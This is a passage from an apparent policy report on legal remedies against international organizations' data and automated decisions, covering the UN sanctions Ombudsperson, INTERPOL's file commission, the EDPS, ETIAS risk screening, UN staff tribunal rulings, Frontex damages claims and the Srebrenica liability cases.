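The post is not very secure either. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held it on a consultant's contract until 2021, resigned over what he considered weak safeguards for its independence. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes that the current mandate runs until June 2027. The Council then has to renew it.

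The Ombudsperson covers only this one list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists, including the one for the Taliban, have to use an office called the Focal Point, which has much weaker powers. The Focal Point also receives complaints from people whom officials have confused with someone on the list. If automated screening flags a man only because he shares a name with someone on the list, he has no listing for the Ombudsperson to remove. The false match results from how loosely a bank or border agency has set its software to match names, and neither UN office can change that setting.

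### How the Kadi cases changed the procedure

Much of the pressure for an Ombudsperson came from the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001. The EU froze his assets by copying the UN list into its own law. Kadi could not sue the UN, so he challenged the EU's measure. In 2008 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in his favour because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it.

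The UN Charter obliged European governments to freeze Kadi's money, but their own highest court had now ruled that they could not do so in this way. More successful lawsuits could have made the list unenforceable across the EU. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the ruling.

The EU meanwhile sent Kadi a summary of the committee's reasons and froze his assets again. In September 2010 the EU's General Court annulled that measure too, finding that the new Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court. Nine months later the Security Council gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations their present force. The committee removed Kadi from the list in October 2012 after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case. In 2013 the CJEU dismissed the appeals against the 2010 judgment, holding that none of the allegations against him could justify the freeze.

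The timing of the reforms suggests that Kadi's cases mattered a great deal, and the Council corrected the same weakness that the General Court had criticized. Criticism of the sanctions by courts in Canada and Britain also contributed, as did pressure from several governments for a fairer procedure.

Kadi's method is hard to copy in an aid programme. The UN needed European governments to freeze his money, and European judges could annul the freeze. WFP can leave the widow in Tripoli off its list without any government's approval, so courts have no similar government act to annul.

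### INTERPOL's commission

INTERPOL passes requests and information between the police forces of its member countries. In a red notice, it asks them to locate and provisionally arrest someone so that another country can seek that person's extradition. Governments sometimes misuse these notices to pursue critics abroad, and the person named in a notice may learn of it only when a border guard's computer finds a match.

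Anyone can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files whether INTERPOL has data about them, and can ask for that data to be corrected or deleted. Requests are free under the statute that INTERPOL (2016) adopted for the commission. The commission should decide within a month whether a request is admissible. It then has four months to decide on access and nine months to decide on correction or deletion, though it can extend both limits.

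A Requests Chamber of five lawyers decides each case, usually without a hearing. At any stage it can order provisional measures, such as blocking a notice while it considers the case. Its decisions are final and bind INTERPOL. The General Secretariat, INTERPOL's permanent staff, has a month to carry them out and must alert the other countries that received the data.

The commission was much weaker before its 2016 statute. In 2013 Beneyto reported complaints that it gave no reasons, could not issue binding remedies and did not let each side answer the other. The statute required reasons and made the decisions binding. Immunity was one motive for the change. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a report by European defence lawyers, quotes the commission's chair at the time of the change, who warned INTERPOL's members that without an effective remedy the organization "might be exposed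 to challenges to its immunity". McHenry and Kamara confirmed in *Speech delivered by Ms Teresa McHenry, Chairperson of the CCF* (2024) that INTERPOL relies on the commission when it defends its immunity in national courts.

**How many requests succeed**

The predecessor of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session, according to Red Notice Law Journal (2026), a law firm's blog. The CCF admitted 975 requests in 2017 and 2,586 in 2024, when it also completed a record 2,717. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) gives the 2024 totals and reports that the data broke INTERPOL's rules in about 60% of deletion requests.

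People who apply to the commission tend to have grounds for complaint, so their cases do not show that 60% of all INTERPOL's data is unlawful. Many of the successful cases were also easy to decide, sometimes because the country that had supplied the data never answered the commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the commission decided at its full sessions, the data complied with the rules 65% of the time. The overall share of compliant data rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the commission's reports, cited in Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* (2026). Countries have become better at replying, which partly explains the rise.

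One of the commission's best features is that it may delete a country's record on someone if the country won't explain its accusation. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme made people disprove debts that the government had never established.

The commission considers only whether the data complies with INTERPOL's rules, which among other things forbid the organization to take part in political matters. It does not decide whether the accused person is guilty or whether either side's account is true. McHenry and Kamara acknowledged critics' worry that a government familiar with these limits could present a political prosecution as an ordinary fraud case. The commission can look at the context, but it cannot hear witnesses as a trial court would.

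**Delays and undisclosed arguments**

The commission often misses its deadlines, according to INTERPOL's own *CCF sessions and decisions*. It has had too few staff, and some of the delay came from the General Secretariat, which in 2024 sometimes took up to six months to confirm whether it had any data on an applicant. INTERPOL's members raised the commission's budget from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. McHenry expected the delays to get worse in 2025 before improving in 2026.

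Based on the 2024 budget, each completed request cost about €920 on average. That is reasonable for lifting an arrest notice, but an aid agency would struggle to justify spending that much on a $600 claim.

ECBA's main complaint is that applicants see the police bureau's reply too late to answer it. A country's bureau usually has some idea of the applicant's arguments and can reply to the commission, but the applicant first sees a summary of that reply in the final decision. He can then ask for a revision only if he discovers new facts. ECBA wants the commission to send him the reply, except for any confidential parts, and allow 30 days for a response. This is a modest request, since the applicant will eventually read the same information.

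**The 2025 amendments**

In November 2025 INTERPOL's General Assembly changed the statute of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF). The General Secretariat now has 45 days to tell the commission whether it has data on an applicant. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, welcome this limit. They are much more critical of a rule that makes the commission wait if the General Secretariat is already reviewing the same data, because that review has no firm deadline. They give the example of someone detained and facing extradition on an old red notice that nobody has checked under current standards. That person may be extradited before the commission can block the notice.

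The statute still allows provisional measures "at any time during the proceedings", so the commission could reasonably read the new rule as applying only to its final decision. INTERPOL has promised further guidance.

Another amendment restricts the commission's access to messages that national police bureaus send each other directly. INTERPOL's *About the CCF* explains that the commission cannot review these messages unless someone reports a serious violation of the rules. By 2021, police forces were exchanging more than 28 million free-text messages a year through INTERPOL's network. Bromund and colleagues, who work on behalf of people challenging notices, expect abusive governments to exploit this limit. They are probably right, since the target of a secret message is unlikely to know enough to report it.

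The members' independence also depends partly on the states whose data they review. INTERPOL's General Assembly elects all seven members of the commission. The current members' terms end on 11 March 2027, and INTERPOL (2026) scheduled the election of their successors for its meeting in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026. Five of them were candidates for re-election. Only a vote of the Assembly can remove a sitting member, and the commission chooses its own staff.

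**Checking the system as well as the record**

The Requests Chamber reviews the record about one person. The commission's Supervisory and Advisory Chamber can review how INTERPOL processes data in general, and can issue binding decisions to correct breaches of the rules. One of the chamber's three members must be an expert in electronic data processing. In 2023 it advised on more than a dozen projects, some involving large datasets or artificial intelligence, and in 2024 it carried out three spot checks.

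If INTERPOL introduced a program that ranked people by how dangerous they seemed, the Requests Chamber could delete one person's data and the Supervisory and Advisory Chamber could order changes to the program. Few substitutes for a court combine these powers. The statute gives individuals no right to start a general check, but the same person chairs both chambers and their members can consult each other. If a fault appears in many requests, people able to correct it could therefore learn of it.

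### The Red Cross commission

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and traces missing people in wars. It is a private Swiss association, but many countries grant it immunities similar to those of organizations made up of states. Under data protection rules it adopted in 2015, people can ask to see, correct or delete its records about them. Its Data Protection Office tries to resolve any disagreement, and an independent data protection commission can then review the case. The commission can also examine more generally whether the ICRC follows these rules.

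Much less is publicly known about the ICRC commission's cases than about INTERPOL's, so it is hard to judge how well the commission works. Unlike INTERPOL, the ICRC does not issue arrest requests, and a prisoner may have more to fear from a government obtaining his ICRC file than from an error in it.

Still, the ICRC depends on confidentiality at least as much as WFP or UNHCR, and it has accepted outside review of its files. An aid agency could give a similar commission the power to correct family records. For the commission to help with a faulty formula as well, the agency would have to let it examine the scores and how they are calculated.

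### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has the broadest powers of the bodies discussed here. It oversees how EU institutions and agencies use personal data. Anyone whose data these institutions and agencies handle can complain to the EDPS, wherever they live, and it can also investigate on its own initiative. It can order an agency to correct or delete data, ban a use of data and impose fines.

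The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had its biggest confrontation with Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol may keep personal data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims and witnesses. National police forces had sent it huge datasets that included many people with no connection to any crime, and Europol had kept them without checking whose data it was allowed to hold. The EDPS reprimanded Europol in September 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and delete the data of anyone it had not categorized by then. It gave Europol a year to do the same with data it already held.

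This was group correction on a very large scale, but most of its effect did not last. An amended Europol law that came into force in June 2022 gave the agency 18 months to sort new datasets, extendable to three years, and let it keep using many older ones under certain conditions. The European Commission had proposed wider powers for Europol in 2020, before the order, so the law was not simply retaliation. But its provisions on older data undid much of what the EDPS had ordered. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul those provisions, and the court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023.

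The outcome resembles the Cambodian microfinance case, in which IFC's board overruled its own complaints body. But in Europol's case, an elected parliament and national governments changed the law through a public procedure. A data authority has to accept a valid new law, even one that legalizes what it has just prohibited.

The EU's AI Act also makes the EDPS the supervisor of EU bodies' own AI systems. The EDPS can investigate complaints under the Act and fine EU bodies up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited system. It set up an AI unit in October 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS* (2025). The unit should help it examine how a system scores people as well as what is in their files.

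### A travel permit that depends on risk rules

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) combines all these kinds of record with an automated risk assessment. People who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans, Brazilians and Britons, have to apply online and pay €20 before they travel. After several postponements, the EU set the launch for the last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period of at least six months in which people without a permit can still enter. It is therefore too early for meaningful error rates.

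Software compares each application with EU databases, Europol's data, INTERPOL's records and a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime. An unjustified INTERPOL notice could therefore also cause problems for an applicant.

The software also applies screening rules, which look for combinations of characteristics that officials associate with a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. Staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, write the indicators, which can use an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and occupation. The 2018 ETIAS regulation forbids indicators based solely on age or sex, or on characteristics such as race and religion. City of residence and occupation can still be close substitutes for ethnic or social origin.

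If nothing matches, the system issues the permit automatically. A match is called a hit, and it leads to the following steps:

1. Frontex staff check whether the data that produced the hit really corresponds to the applicant. If it does not, and there is no other hit, the applicant gets the permit.
2. If the hit is genuine, or they are unsure, the case goes to a national unit in one of the participating countries.
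3. The national unit can ask for documents or an interview, and then grants or refuses the permit. It must assess the applicant individually and may not refuse automatically because of a hit on a screening rule.

Suppose that 1% of all applicants would overstay, but 4% of cooks in their twenties from a certain city would. If a rule flagged these cooks, 96 of every 100 people flagged would have gone home on time, even though the higher rate would make the rule look well founded. The Frontex check would not help them, because they really are young cooks from that city. They would depend on an official in the national unit being willing to disregard the hit. If officials nearly always refused flagged applicants, the rule would in effect determine the decision, as in the *SCHUFA* credit-scoring case.

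Like fraud models, the rules can also reinforce themselves, because officials may base them partly on a group's unusually high refusal rates.

**Appealing a refusal**

An applicant can appeal in the country that refused the permit, under that country's law. Immunity does not block the appeal, because a national authority made the decision. The refusal must state a ground, such as an illegal immigration risk, but the regulation does not expressly require officials to reveal which screening rule flagged the application. A cook who knew only that officials considered her an immigration risk might send proof of her job and savings without realizing that her occupation had counted against her.

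A 2022 CJEU ruling on the screening of airline passenger data could help her. The court held that a judge reviewing a decision based on such screening must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The applicant should normally be able to examine them too, unless state security requires secrecy. The same reasoning should apply to ETIAS, though the ruling concerned a different law.

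Even if she won, the judgment would directly change only her own refusal. Frontex would still control the indicators. It must consult a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, on which the EDPS has a seat, but the board only advises. The EDPS can use its stronger powers over Frontex if the screening breaks data protection law, but it would find it harder to object to a lawful rule that was not very accurate.

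The AI Act may not close this gap soon. It classifies many systems for assessing migration risk as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for their testing and human oversight. But simple rules that officials write by hand may not count as AI. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if their AI components enter service before August 2027.

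### Applying the seven tests

The table leaves out the ICRC's commission, because too little is known about how it works in practice.

| Test | Sanctions Ombudsperson | INTERPOL's commission | EDPS | Appeal against an ETIAS refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Yes, for people and groups on one list | Yes, for anyone | Yes, for anyone whose data an EU body handles | Yes, for refused applicants |
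| Independent | Largely, but with weak job security | Largely, but member countries elect it | Yes | Yes, if a court hears the appeal |
| Access to the model and data | Only what governments agree to share | INTERPOL's files, but few direct messages | Yes, within EU bodies | The file; probably the screening rule |
| Technical skill | Mainly legal | Has a data-processing expert and can hire others | Yes, including an AI unit | Depends on the court and its experts |
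| Power to suspend | No; sanctions continue during the review | Yes, though the 2025 rules may delay it | Yes | Depends on national law |
| Power over groups | No | Yes, through its supervisory chamber | Yes | Not directly |
| Binding result | Yes, unless the committee or the Council overrides it | Yes | Yes, but legislators can change the law | Yes |

The Ombudsperson reviews the record about a person but has no power over the software that searches for it. INTERPOL's commission and the EDPS can examine both the record and the system that uses it, so they come closest to what someone harmed by an automated decision needs. They also have clear rules to enforce. But like the Inspection Panel, a similar commission at an aid agency could do little about a badly inaccurate score if the rules did not require the agency to test its formula.

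If officials in Mongolia used the UN's goTravel software to stop a traveller, these bodies could do little for him. He could try to have an entry removed if the match came from an INTERPOL notice or the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. But neither INTERPOL's commission nor the Ombudsperson could examine a risk indicator that a Mongolian analyst had written, and the EDPS has no authority over the UN or Mongolia.

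## Courts inside international organizations

The UN has judges who can demand its documents, cancel its decisions and order it to pay compensation, but they hear only employment and pension disputes. Immunity keeps staff from suing in national courts, so most large organizations have set up an administrative tribunal to hear employment claims. *Waite and Kennedy* gave them another reason to keep one, because the European Court of Human Rights held that whether claimants have a reasonable alternative to national courts is a material factor in deciding if immunity is permissible. Several UN employees have challenged decisions that software or statistical analysis helped to make, and their cases are the best guide to how judges inside an organization would review an automated decision.

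### From complaint to judgment

An employee who objects to a decision normally must first request management evaluation, in which the administration reviews its own decision. She can then go to the Dispute Tribunal and, if she loses, to the Appeals Tribunal. The time limits below are in calendar days.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Management evaluation | The administration | Request within 60 days of learning of the decision; answer due in 30 days at Headquarters, 45 elsewhere |
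| Dispute Tribunal | Usually one judge | File within 90 days of the answer, or of the date it was due |
| Appeals Tribunal | Usually three judges | File within 60 days of receiving the judgment |

The UN Dispute Tribunal's judges are more independent than anyone who hears a refugee's appeal for cash assistance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Statute of the United Nations Dispute Tribunal* (2023), the Assembly appoints them for a single seven-year term, and only the Assembly can remove them. They can order the UN to produce any document they consider necessary, and their judgments bind the UN.

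Their power to suspend a decision is narrower. While management evaluation is under way, a judge can suspend a decision that appears unlawful if the case is urgent and the harm would be irreparable. After that, the judge cannot suspend decisions on appointment, promotion or termination. A rejected candidate who wants to stop the UN from filling a post therefore has to act within weeks.

If she wins, the tribunal can cancel the decision or order the UN to do what it should have done. In cases about appointment, promotion or termination, the UN may pay a sum set by the judge instead. Compensation for harm normally cannot exceed two years' net base salary, though a judge can award more in exceptional cases.

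Since *Sanwidi*, a 2010 ruling of the Appeals Tribunal, the judges have asked whether a decision was lawful, rational, procedurally correct and proportionate. They do not ask whether they would have made the same choice. A rational decision rests on relevant considerations and is not arbitrary, and a proportionate one is no harsher than its purpose requires.

The UN benefits from a "presumption of regularity". Once it makes a minimal showing that it considered a candidate fully and fairly, the candidate needs clear and convincing evidence to prove otherwise.

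The International Labour Organization (ILO) tribunal serves dozens of organizations, including WFP, while UNHCR's staff use the UN's tribunals. The World Bank's tribunal covers the World Bank Group. Employees must first use internal remedies, and then have 90 days to file at the ILO's tribunal or 120 days at the Bank's. Neither of these two tribunals has a second level of appeal. The ILO's tribunal can also hear disputes over ILO contracts with outsiders if the contract provides for it.

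### Rejected by a form

Vladislav Krioutchkov, a Russian translator at a UN office in Bangkok, applied in 2016 for a more senior post in Vienna through Inspira, the UN's recruitment website. According to *Screening applications*, a guide for UN recruiters, Inspira automatically checks applications against a job's minimum requirements, though some cases need a recruiter's review. Krioutchkov's Soviet university had called his degree a "diploma", so he chose "certificate/diploma" on the form. The UN rejected him for lacking a first degree, although it had previously cleared him for posts at the same grade.

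The Dispute Tribunal ruled for Krioutchkov in 2018, believing that a human resources officer had made the mistake. The UN appealed, arguing that the screening was automatic and that the form had offered him better options. In *Krioutchkov v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2019), the UN Appeals Tribunal held that it was "irrelevant" whether an officer had done the screening. It said the case depended on which options the form had offered when he applied, which the lower tribunal had a duty to find out, and sent the case back for more evidence.

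Krioutchkov had brought a similar case about another post. When that case also went back to the Dispute Tribunal, the tribunal established which degrees Inspira listed for his university (United Nations, *UNDT/2019/184, Krioutchkov*). But he eventually lost. The Appeals Tribunal found that a manual for applicants had given him the information he needed to enter his degree correctly (United Nations, *2020-UNAT-1066, Krioutchkov*).

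The 2019 ruling helps anyone challenging software, because a complainant does not have to establish whether a person or a program made the decision, and the judge must ask for evidence that only the organization has. The final result is less encouraging, because the applicant was held responsible for understanding a confusing form that a manual explained.

### An exam that changed after marking

Yonas Negasa, a security officer in South Sudan, took a multiple-choice exam in 2020 to qualify for a professional post. After marking it, UN staff looked for questions that put groups such as women or external candidates at a statistical disadvantage, and deleted nine. In one part of the exam, this left Negasa with 6 correct answers out of 16 (37.5%), below the 40% minimum.

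The UN described this as standard practice but disclosed little about it. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Negasa v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2022), Judge Francesco Buffa listed what was missing:

- the analysis itself;
- the deleted questions and the reason for deleting each one;
- the groups compared and how the questions affected them;
- the precautions against identifying or favouring particular candidates.

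In *Yonas Negasa v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), the UN Appeals Tribunal upheld an order requiring the UN to give Negasa a new test or pay him six months' salary. It did so because unannounced deletions had made the exam "unreasonable, unjust and plainly not transparent".

The appeal judges objected to the timing and secrecy of the UN's analysis, though the UN had a good reason for doing it. The UN could have tested the questions beforehand, or at least told candidates how it might change the scoring. An organization that read the ruling carelessly might stop checking for bias.

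The case also raises doubts about the tribunal's technical skill. Buffa calculated that nine more correct answers would have brought Negasa's total to 330.36, still short of the 337.5 he needed. But Buffa added the 45 points for those answers to a score that the UN had already scaled up to make up for the missing questions. With all the original questions counted, Negasa could have reached only about 307. The mistake did not affect the result, and Buffa had a better reason to rule for Negasa, since the UN had also set the pass mark after the exam. But a similar mistake could decide a case about a scoring formula.

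### Hidden criteria and missing records

People can also apply criteria that candidates don't know about. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Rao v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2022), a job advertisement asked for experience in "leading large teams", but the hiring manager rejected anyone who had not supervised at least ten people. The judge accepted that the manager could set a threshold but found it unfair to replace leading with supervising without telling the candidates. A model can likewise replace a published requirement with an easily measured fact.

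That argument became harder to win in 2024, when the Appeals Tribunal held that a hiring manager may consider factors beyond the advertised requirements, as long as they are not arbitrary, irrational or capricious.

More recently, the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Samandarov v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) concerned a human rights officer who had applied for a humanitarian post in Kabul. The UN's evidence of its reasons was an undated, unsigned table that rated him "suitable" and then "not relevant". An official explained the comment only in an email sent after the decision. The judge refused to treat either document as a record made at the time, so the UN lost the benefit of the presumption of regularity.

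Samandarov lost anyway under the "no difference" principle, which lets a decision stand if a lawful process would inevitably have produced the same result. The judge read his application, found no mention of work on humanitarian access and called his rejection "an irrefutable foregone conclusion". That standard is hard to meet with one omission, especially as the advertisement had not listed such work as required experience. In another Kabul recruitment case that year, the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025) also gave the shortlisting records no weight but still rejected the claim.

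### A candidate ranked by a model

No published judgment appears to concern a model trained on past hiring decisions to shortlist candidates. Suppose the UN introduced one, and Leila, a UN statistician in Nairobi, applied for a promotion and scored 46 points, below the cut-off of 50. She suspects the model penalized her for a three-year career break.

A judge would first ask whether UN rules allowed such a ranking. The rules that permit automatic checks of minimum requirements do not obviously permit software to reject a qualified candidate because she differs from people the UN hired before. To show that the ranking was rational, the UN would need evidence that the score was related to job performance. On procedure, the judge would ask whether the UN had fixed the cut-off in advance and kept a record of her score. Rejecting her outright might also be disproportionate if a recruiter could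 easily have read the files of everyone near the cut-off.

The judge should follow *Krioutchkov* and order the UN to produce the version of the model it used, Leila's data and the test results for different groups. An expert could then recalculate her score without the career break. The UN could argue that the error made no difference if her score rose only to 47, but not if it rose to 58. Even at 47, a judge should accept that argument only if the rest of the model was sound.

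Even if Leila won, other people whom the model had rejected would not be reconsidered as a result. Employees can join a case if they are entitled to appeal the same decision, but each rejection is usually a separate decision. InDepthNews (2026) criticizes a ruling in which the tribunal refused a collective claim about recruitment rosters and held that people were not harmed until they applied for a post and failed. On that reasoning, staff could not challenge a screening model before it rejected them.

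*An Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a study of how courts would handle a faulty hiring algorithm, explains that an Austrian administrative court could ask the Constitutional Court to strike down the law authorizing the algorithm. The UN's judges can cancel a decision and refer a case to the Secretary-General for possible action, but they have no comparable way to strike down the rule authorizing a model.

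### Face checks for pensioners

Every year, the UN pension fund asks retirees and other beneficiaries to prove that they are alive. Since 2021 they have been able to do this with an app that uses facial recognition and checks their location, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UNJSPF Digital Certificate of Entitlement*. No published judgment appears to concern a pensioner whom the app failed to recognize, perhaps partly because the app is optional and people can still use a paper form.

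If the fund stopped a pension after a failed check, the pensioner would first ask the fund for an internal review, then go to a committee of the pension board. The pensioner would have 90 days from the committee's decision to appeal to the Appeals Tribunal. *Recent Jurisprudence of the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (Irving, 2025) describes a 2023 dispute over a withdrawal payment in which the tribunal sent the case back for fuller findings of fact and stressed the duty of care. A pensioner could reasonably argue that this duty includes having a person check a failed match before the money stops.

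The UN General Assembly's *Statute of the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2016) allows pension appeals by anyone whose rights come from a staff member's participation in the UN pension fund. A widow who never worked for the UN can therefore claim a survivor's pension in its highest court, but the widow in Tripoli cannot claim food money there.

### Who is left out

The Dispute Tribunal hears claims only from current and former staff, and from people acting for staff who have died or become incapacitated. In 2008 the UN General Assembly decided that interns and most volunteers could request management evaluation but could not go to either tribunal. Drafts of the Dispute Tribunal's statute that year had included a further, disputed category for people who personally work for the UN under other kinds of contract, but the Assembly left it out. Individual contractors usually depend on arbitration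 instead, as the interpreter Reygal did.

External job candidates have trouble even getting evidence. When one asked UNHCR about a hiring decision, the agency replied that only internal candidates could request documents about their applications (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2024).

The tribunal enforces the terms of a person's employment, and aid recipients have no such terms. If the Assembly only added them to the list of who may file, the judges would have no clear rule to apply. The Assembly would also have to give the judges a standard, such as each agency's published selection criteria, and replace the salary-based limit on compensation.

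There is a good case for letting the tribunals hear claims about aid decisions. They have independent judges, powers to obtain evidence and decades of case law on fair selection, and the UN accepts their judgments as binding. Specialized agencies can already join the system by special agreement if they accept its judgments and share the costs, though only for claims by their own staff. A similar agreement could cover aid decisions.

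The strongest objection to opening the UN Dispute Tribunal to people other than staff is the number of claims. The tribunal has three full-time and six half-time judges, equivalent to six full-time posts. If they had heard all 144,000 claims from the 2023–24 cash appeal in Lebanon, each full-time post would have had 24,000 cases. Even 1% of those claims would have added 240 cases per post to the existing employment cases. A hearing could also easily cost more than the $600 at stake, and staff might object to waiting longer for their only court.

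The tribunal would be more useful for deciding a few test cases about whether a formula is lawful and works as the agency says. Someone else would have to correct individual files. The judges would need the power to hear claims from everyone affected, and an expert to check the calculations. Governments have shown little sign of wanting this, and have declined to let even many of the people who work for the UN bring claims.

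### Outsiders who can sue the European Union

The European Union's treaties require it to pay for damage that its institutions and agencies unlawfully cause, and give the EU's own courts the power to decide such claims. People who don't work for the EU can sue, including those who live outside it. They must show that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals and that the breach caused actual damage.

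Two damages claims against Frontex, the EU's border agency, have tested how useful this right is. One came from a Syrian family who reached Greece in 2016 and said they wanted asylum. Within days, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye in a joint return operation. The EU's General Court dismissed their claim in 2023. It found no direct link between Frontex's conduct and the family's losses because Greece, not Frontex, decides on returns and asylum.

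The CJEU set aside most of that judgment on 18 December 2025 in *Case C‑679/23 P* (2025), known as *WS and Others v Frontex*. It held that Frontex had to check for itself that a return decision existed for each person on the flight. Greece's responsibility therefore did not rule out Frontex's own. *The Luxembourg Showdown*, a commentary on the rulings, welcomes the end of Frontex's image as a "mere executor" of states' decisions.

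The other claim came from Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian who says he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 to seek asylum. He says Greek authorities forced him back out to sea the same day while Frontex was operating in the area. The General Court dismissed his claim because he had not proved that this happened to him.

The CJEU overturned that decision too. According to its press release, *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), the lower court should have adjusted the burden of proof and looked at the evidence Frontex held. Someone in Hamoudi's position need only provide prima facie evidence, enough to make the account plausible, and the court must then investigate. People forced back to sea can rarely collect proof, while a border agency may have flight logs and surveillance images. Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation*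 (2026) describes the ruling as a possible first step towards ending Frontex's "de-facto legal immunity".

Neither ruling awarded any money. Both cases went back to the General Court. Kunst (2026) explains in *Frontex before the EU Courts* that the General Court had made serious errors on the burden of proof, causation and Frontex's duties. By the time of the rulings, the family had been waiting nine years since their flight, and Hamoudi more than five since the events on Samos.

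### When the organization holds all the data

The burden of proof can decide a case about an automated decision before anyone looks at the program. If the widow in Tripoli had to prove that the outdated record pushed her score over the cut-off, she would lose, because the agencies have the formula and the comparison scores. Under the approach in *Hamoudi*, the outdated record and the refusal should be enough to make a judge ask for the calculation. If an agency could not produce it, the judge could reasonably infer that the error had caused her to lose the cash.

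An agency might object that thousands of families would allege errors just to force it to disclose their scores. Requiring plausible evidence of a particular error would exclude many of those claims. If the agency has kept the file and the formula, checking the remaining claims should also be much easier than reconstructing what happened at sea, because a computer can recalculate a score in seconds.

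The UN's presumption of regularity works against complainants, since a minimal showing by the organization shifts the burden to them. Under *Samandarov*, the UN loses that advantage if it kept no proper record at the time. For automated decisions, a minimal showing should include the data and the program version that produced the result. A general description of how the system works should not be enough.

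*WS and Others* matters when several bodies share a decision. For example, a traveller refused an ETIAS permit could argue that Frontex was responsible for an unlawful screening rule, even though a national official signed the refusal. She would still have to show that the breach was serious and caused her loss, which would be difficult if the official had genuinely assessed her case.

She would also have to go to two courts, one in the country that refused her and one in Luxembourg for her claim against Frontex. *On Frontex’s Operational Powers, Allocation of Responsibility for Fundamental Rights Violations* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fragmented justice". A refugee in Kakuma who disputes her category can go only to a national court, because no court like the one in Luxembourg hears claims by outsiders against the UN.

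## Claims against states, contractors and software suppliers

A refugee in Kakuma who cannot sue WFP or UNHCR may still be able to sue a government or software company that worked with them. A government has no international immunity in its own courts, and most companies have none anywhere. But the claimant has to show that the defendant itself did something wrong, even though WFP or UNHCR may have made the final decision.

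### The Dutch soldiers at Srebrenica

The Srebrenica families lost their case against the UN, but some of them won against the Netherlands, whose soldiers had served in Srebrenica as UN peacekeepers. Hasan Nuhanović was an interpreter at the Dutch battalion's base. When the town fell in July 1995, his parents and brother took refuge there. He had a UN pass and could leave with the soldiers, but the soldiers sent his family away, and Bosnian Serb forces murdered all three. Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion, was also sent away and murdered.

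The Netherlands argued that the battalion had been under UN command. In 2013 the country's highest court held that the UN and a state can both be responsible for the same act, which lawyers call dual attribution. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *State responsible for death of three Muslim men in Srebrenica* (2013) explains that the state was responsible because it had "effective control" over what the soldiers did. Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013) points out that the judges therefore did not have to decide whether the UN also had effective control. This helps claimants, who may have no access to the UN's evidence.

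According to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, no government had previously been held responsible for its peacekeepers' conduct under a UN mandate. The dispute began in 2002. Dutch News' *Dutch state agrees compensation deal with five Srebrenica relatives* (2015) reported that the state later apologized and agreed to pay five relatives several tens of thousands of euros.

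A larger case, brought by the Mothers of Srebrenica foundation, shows how narrow the test of effective control is. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that a state is responsible only for specific acts that it actually controlled. General instructions are not enough, and neither is the power to prevent an act or to discipline the soldiers. The court relied partly on a 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice, which found that "heavy subsidies" to Nicaraguan rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did.

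The battalion's acts up to 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995 were therefore attributable only to the UN. The UN and the Dutch government then decided on an evacuation, and from that point the Dutch state had effective control. About 350 men were hidden inside the base, and the soldiers knew that Bosnian Serb forces might kill them. The state acted wrongfully because the soldiers never offered these men the choice of staying.

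According to the court's summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), the men inside the base would have had a 10% chance of escape if the soldiers had acted differently, so the Dutch state owed their relatives 10% of their damages. A lower court had estimated the chance at 30%. The state owed nothing for men outside the base, because they had nowhere to hide and the Bosnian Serbs would have taken them whatever the soldiers did.

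The Dutch government set up a compensation commission to spare relatives what it called "protracted, complicated and emotionally taxing proceedings" (Detektor, 2020). Widows could receive €15,000 and other relatives €10,000. The commission received more than 8,000 requests concerning 2,690 victims and made 2,337 payments for 611 of them (Detektor, 2024). Some of the 611 were not on the original list of victims, but their relatives had to prove, usually with eyewitness statements, that the victim had been at the base. Kada Hotić received money for her husband but not for her son, because the commission had heard that he was seen elsewhere.

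A court could use the same percentage method for an automated decision. If an agency had lost the data behind a score, and a judge thought a family would have had a 50 percent chance of receiving $600 with a correct record, the award would be $300.

### States that carry out an organization's decision

In Europe, a state can also be responsible when its own officials carry out what an organization has decided. The leading case began when Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus, had leased. A European Community regulation required Ireland to do so. In 2005 the Strasbourg court held that Ireland still had to answer for its officials' acts. In a survey of its case law, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) describes the test:

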